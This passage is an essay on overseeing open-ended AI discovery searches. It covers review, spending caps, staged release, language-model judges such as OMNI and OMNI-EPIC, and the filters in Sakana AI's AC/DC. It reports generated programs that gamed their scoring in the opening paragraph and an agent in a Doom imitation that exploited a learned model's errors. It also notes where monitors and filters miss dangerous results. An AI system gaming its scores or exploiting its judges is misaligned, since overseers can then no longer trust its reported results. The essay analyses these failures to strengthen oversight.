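*Initialization Improves LLM-Driven Discovery* (2026) reports that researchers manually reviewed generated programs and found some that had gamed the scoring. Genuine solutions had levelled off at a score of about 0.01, so the researchers discarded everything above 0.015. That cutoff was reasonable for a familiar task, but on an unfamiliar one it could discard a breakthrough.

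Overseers could test how far to trust a review by using an experiment that Ecoffet and colleagues suggest for measuring predictability. They would stop a search, make several copies, and let each continue with different random choices. If the copies soon diverge, overseers can learn little about the others by reviewing one. Agreement between the copies is only limited reassurance, because even if 20 independent copies produce nothing dangerous, the true rate of dangerous runs could still be as high as about 14 percent, at the usual 95 percent confidence level.

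Developers can release a system's results in stages. Ecoffet and colleagues suggest training agents in a crude simulator and testing them in a more accurate one before anyone relies on them in the real world. A second simulator would probably have exposed the problem with Feldt's braking software, unless it had the same numerical fault. For findings that are dangerous to publish, Ecoffet and colleagues point to computer security, where researchers try to disclose software flaws responsibly. But other people can't use results as stepping stones while researchers hold them back. Ecoffet and colleagues also compare a society that shares every discovery with one where a central agency controls research. The centrally controlled society would probably make less progress, but the open one would also share better ways of making weapons.

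A spending cap is the easiest check to enforce because it doesn't require anyone to understand the results, but it may end a search too early. Sheth and colleagues note that FunSearch needed about a million iterations to find a useful method for packing bins, so a cap of half a million might have stopped it before it found one. FunSearch had a score that showed whether it was improving. If a search has no score, an overseer could stop it when novelty levels off, as began to happen after about a month with AdA, an agent that Google DeepMind trained on a huge range of simulated games. Sheth and colleagues also suggest capping how complex each output can be, or how much it can differ from the one before, so that reviewers can keep up.

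### Letting a model judge what is interesting

None of these checks identifies which safe results are worth pursuing. In *OMNI*, Zhang, Lehman and colleagues (2023) use a language model to choose them. They argue that such models have learned from their training text what humans find interesting.

OMNI chooses practice tasks for an agent that learns by trial and error. It first favours tasks on which the agent's success rate is changing, since these are neither too easy nor too hard. A language model then labels each remaining task interesting or boring, based on what the agent can already do. OMNI multiplies a boring task's chance of selection by 0.001. If the agent is improving equally fast at making a pickaxe and at collecting seven pieces of wood instead of six, and the model labels only the second task boring, OMNI will choose the pickaxe task about 1,000 times as often.

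The researchers tested OMNI in Crafter, a two-dimensional game similar to *Minecraft*. They mixed 15 interesting tasks with 90 boring variations and 1,023 tasks the agent always failed. Agents that practised random tasks typically learned 3 of the interesting ones, agents guided only by their rate of improvement learned 9, and agents guided by OMNI learned 14. OMNI's agents also learned the most tasks overall.

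But the researchers had decided in advance which tasks were boring, and most of their experiments used easily recognised variations, such as repeated or renamed tasks. The results show that a language model can apply a fairly obvious standard, but they are much weaker evidence that it could recognise a stepping stone whose use nobody can see yet.

Zhang and colleagues developed OMNI partly because searches exploit hand-made measures of novelty. They cite Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. The model's judgement of what is interesting is also a measure. In Crafter it was fairly safe from exploitation because the list of tasks was fixed. In a follow-up system, *OMNI-EPIC* (2024), a language model writes new tasks, and a second step judges each one against similar tasks in the archive. Accepted tasks then serve as stepping stones to further tasks.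 The search therefore has an objective again, which is to produce tasks that are judged interesting, including any approved by mistake.

Even an accurate judge can approve mostly dull proposals. Suppose that 1 percent of proposals are interesting, and that the judge approves 90 percent of those and 5 percent of the rest. Out of 10,000 proposals, it approves 90 interesting ones and 495 dull ones, so only about 15 percent of the approved proposals are interesting. If the system learns from the approved proposals, it will learn mostly from the judge's mistakes.

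Dharna and colleagues describe a case in which a search exploited a learned model's errors. David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber trained an agent inside a neural network's imitation of the game *Doom*. The agent found a way of moving that stopped the monsters from shooting in the imitation but would fail in the real game. A learned model that judges interest instead of predicting a game also has errors that a search could find and exploit.

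Comparisons with people suggest that a language model's judgements of what is interesting are useful but incomplete. *AutoDiscovery* (2025) describes searches for scientific hypotheses under several automatic rewards. People gave the results an average interest rating of 0.74 when the reward was how often a language model called a hypothesis interesting, and 0.76 when it was how surprising the model found the hypothesis. These ratings are uncertain because people disagree about what "interesting" means. *What makes a theorem interesting?* (2026) compares a language model's judgements, and measurable features of theorems, with mathematicians' selections. The judgements and the features complement each other, so the model's judgements alone miss part of what mathematicians look for.

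*Interestingness as an Inductive Heuristic for Future Compression Progress* (2026) raises a more serious doubt about whether a language model can tell a promising path from a dead end in areas where people have no intuitions yet. An open-ended search is supposed to reach these areas, but a model trained on human judgements has the least relevant evidence there. Momennejad and Raileanu instead consider a result interesting if it gives the system a reusable part or a new way of combining parts. This standard depends less on human taste, but a system could still accumulate useless combinations.

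### Filters at Sakana AI

Researchers at the Japanese laboratory Sakana AI use several of these checks together. Dai, Meinardus and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Novel LLM Experts via Task-Capability Coevolution*, describe AC/DC, a system that breeds language models by merging existing ones, and breeds the tasks that test them. People supply the first models and tasks. After that, the system applies these filters:

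- A language model reads each new model's answers to three random tasks and rejects models that write gibberish.
- A language model compares each new task with the three most similar earlier ones and rejects it if it isn't new enough.
- The model that wrote a task tries to solve it, and the system runs the scoring code to find mistakes.
- The system removes tasks that no current model can solve and puts back the tasks they came from.

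These filters test quality more than safety. A model that writes clearly but has learned something dangerous could pass the first one. The last filter keeps out broken tasks, but it may also remove a good task that a later model could solve.

Two of Dharna's co-authors, Cong Lu and Jeff Clune, now work at Recursive, another AI laboratory, though they did most of their work on the paper elsewhere. The paper recommends well-defined objectives, rigorous verification and human scientific judgement. Its support for keeping objectives is notable because it comes from researchers with long experience of open-ended search, but this is their advice and doesn't describe Recursive's own practice.

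AC/DC's results show how much depends on how the final answer is chosen. In one family of models, Dai and colleagues compared a group of eight small models with a single larger one. The group did 8.83 percent better when a question counted as solved if any of the eight answered it correctly, but 2.19 percent worse when an automatic method had to pick one of their answers.
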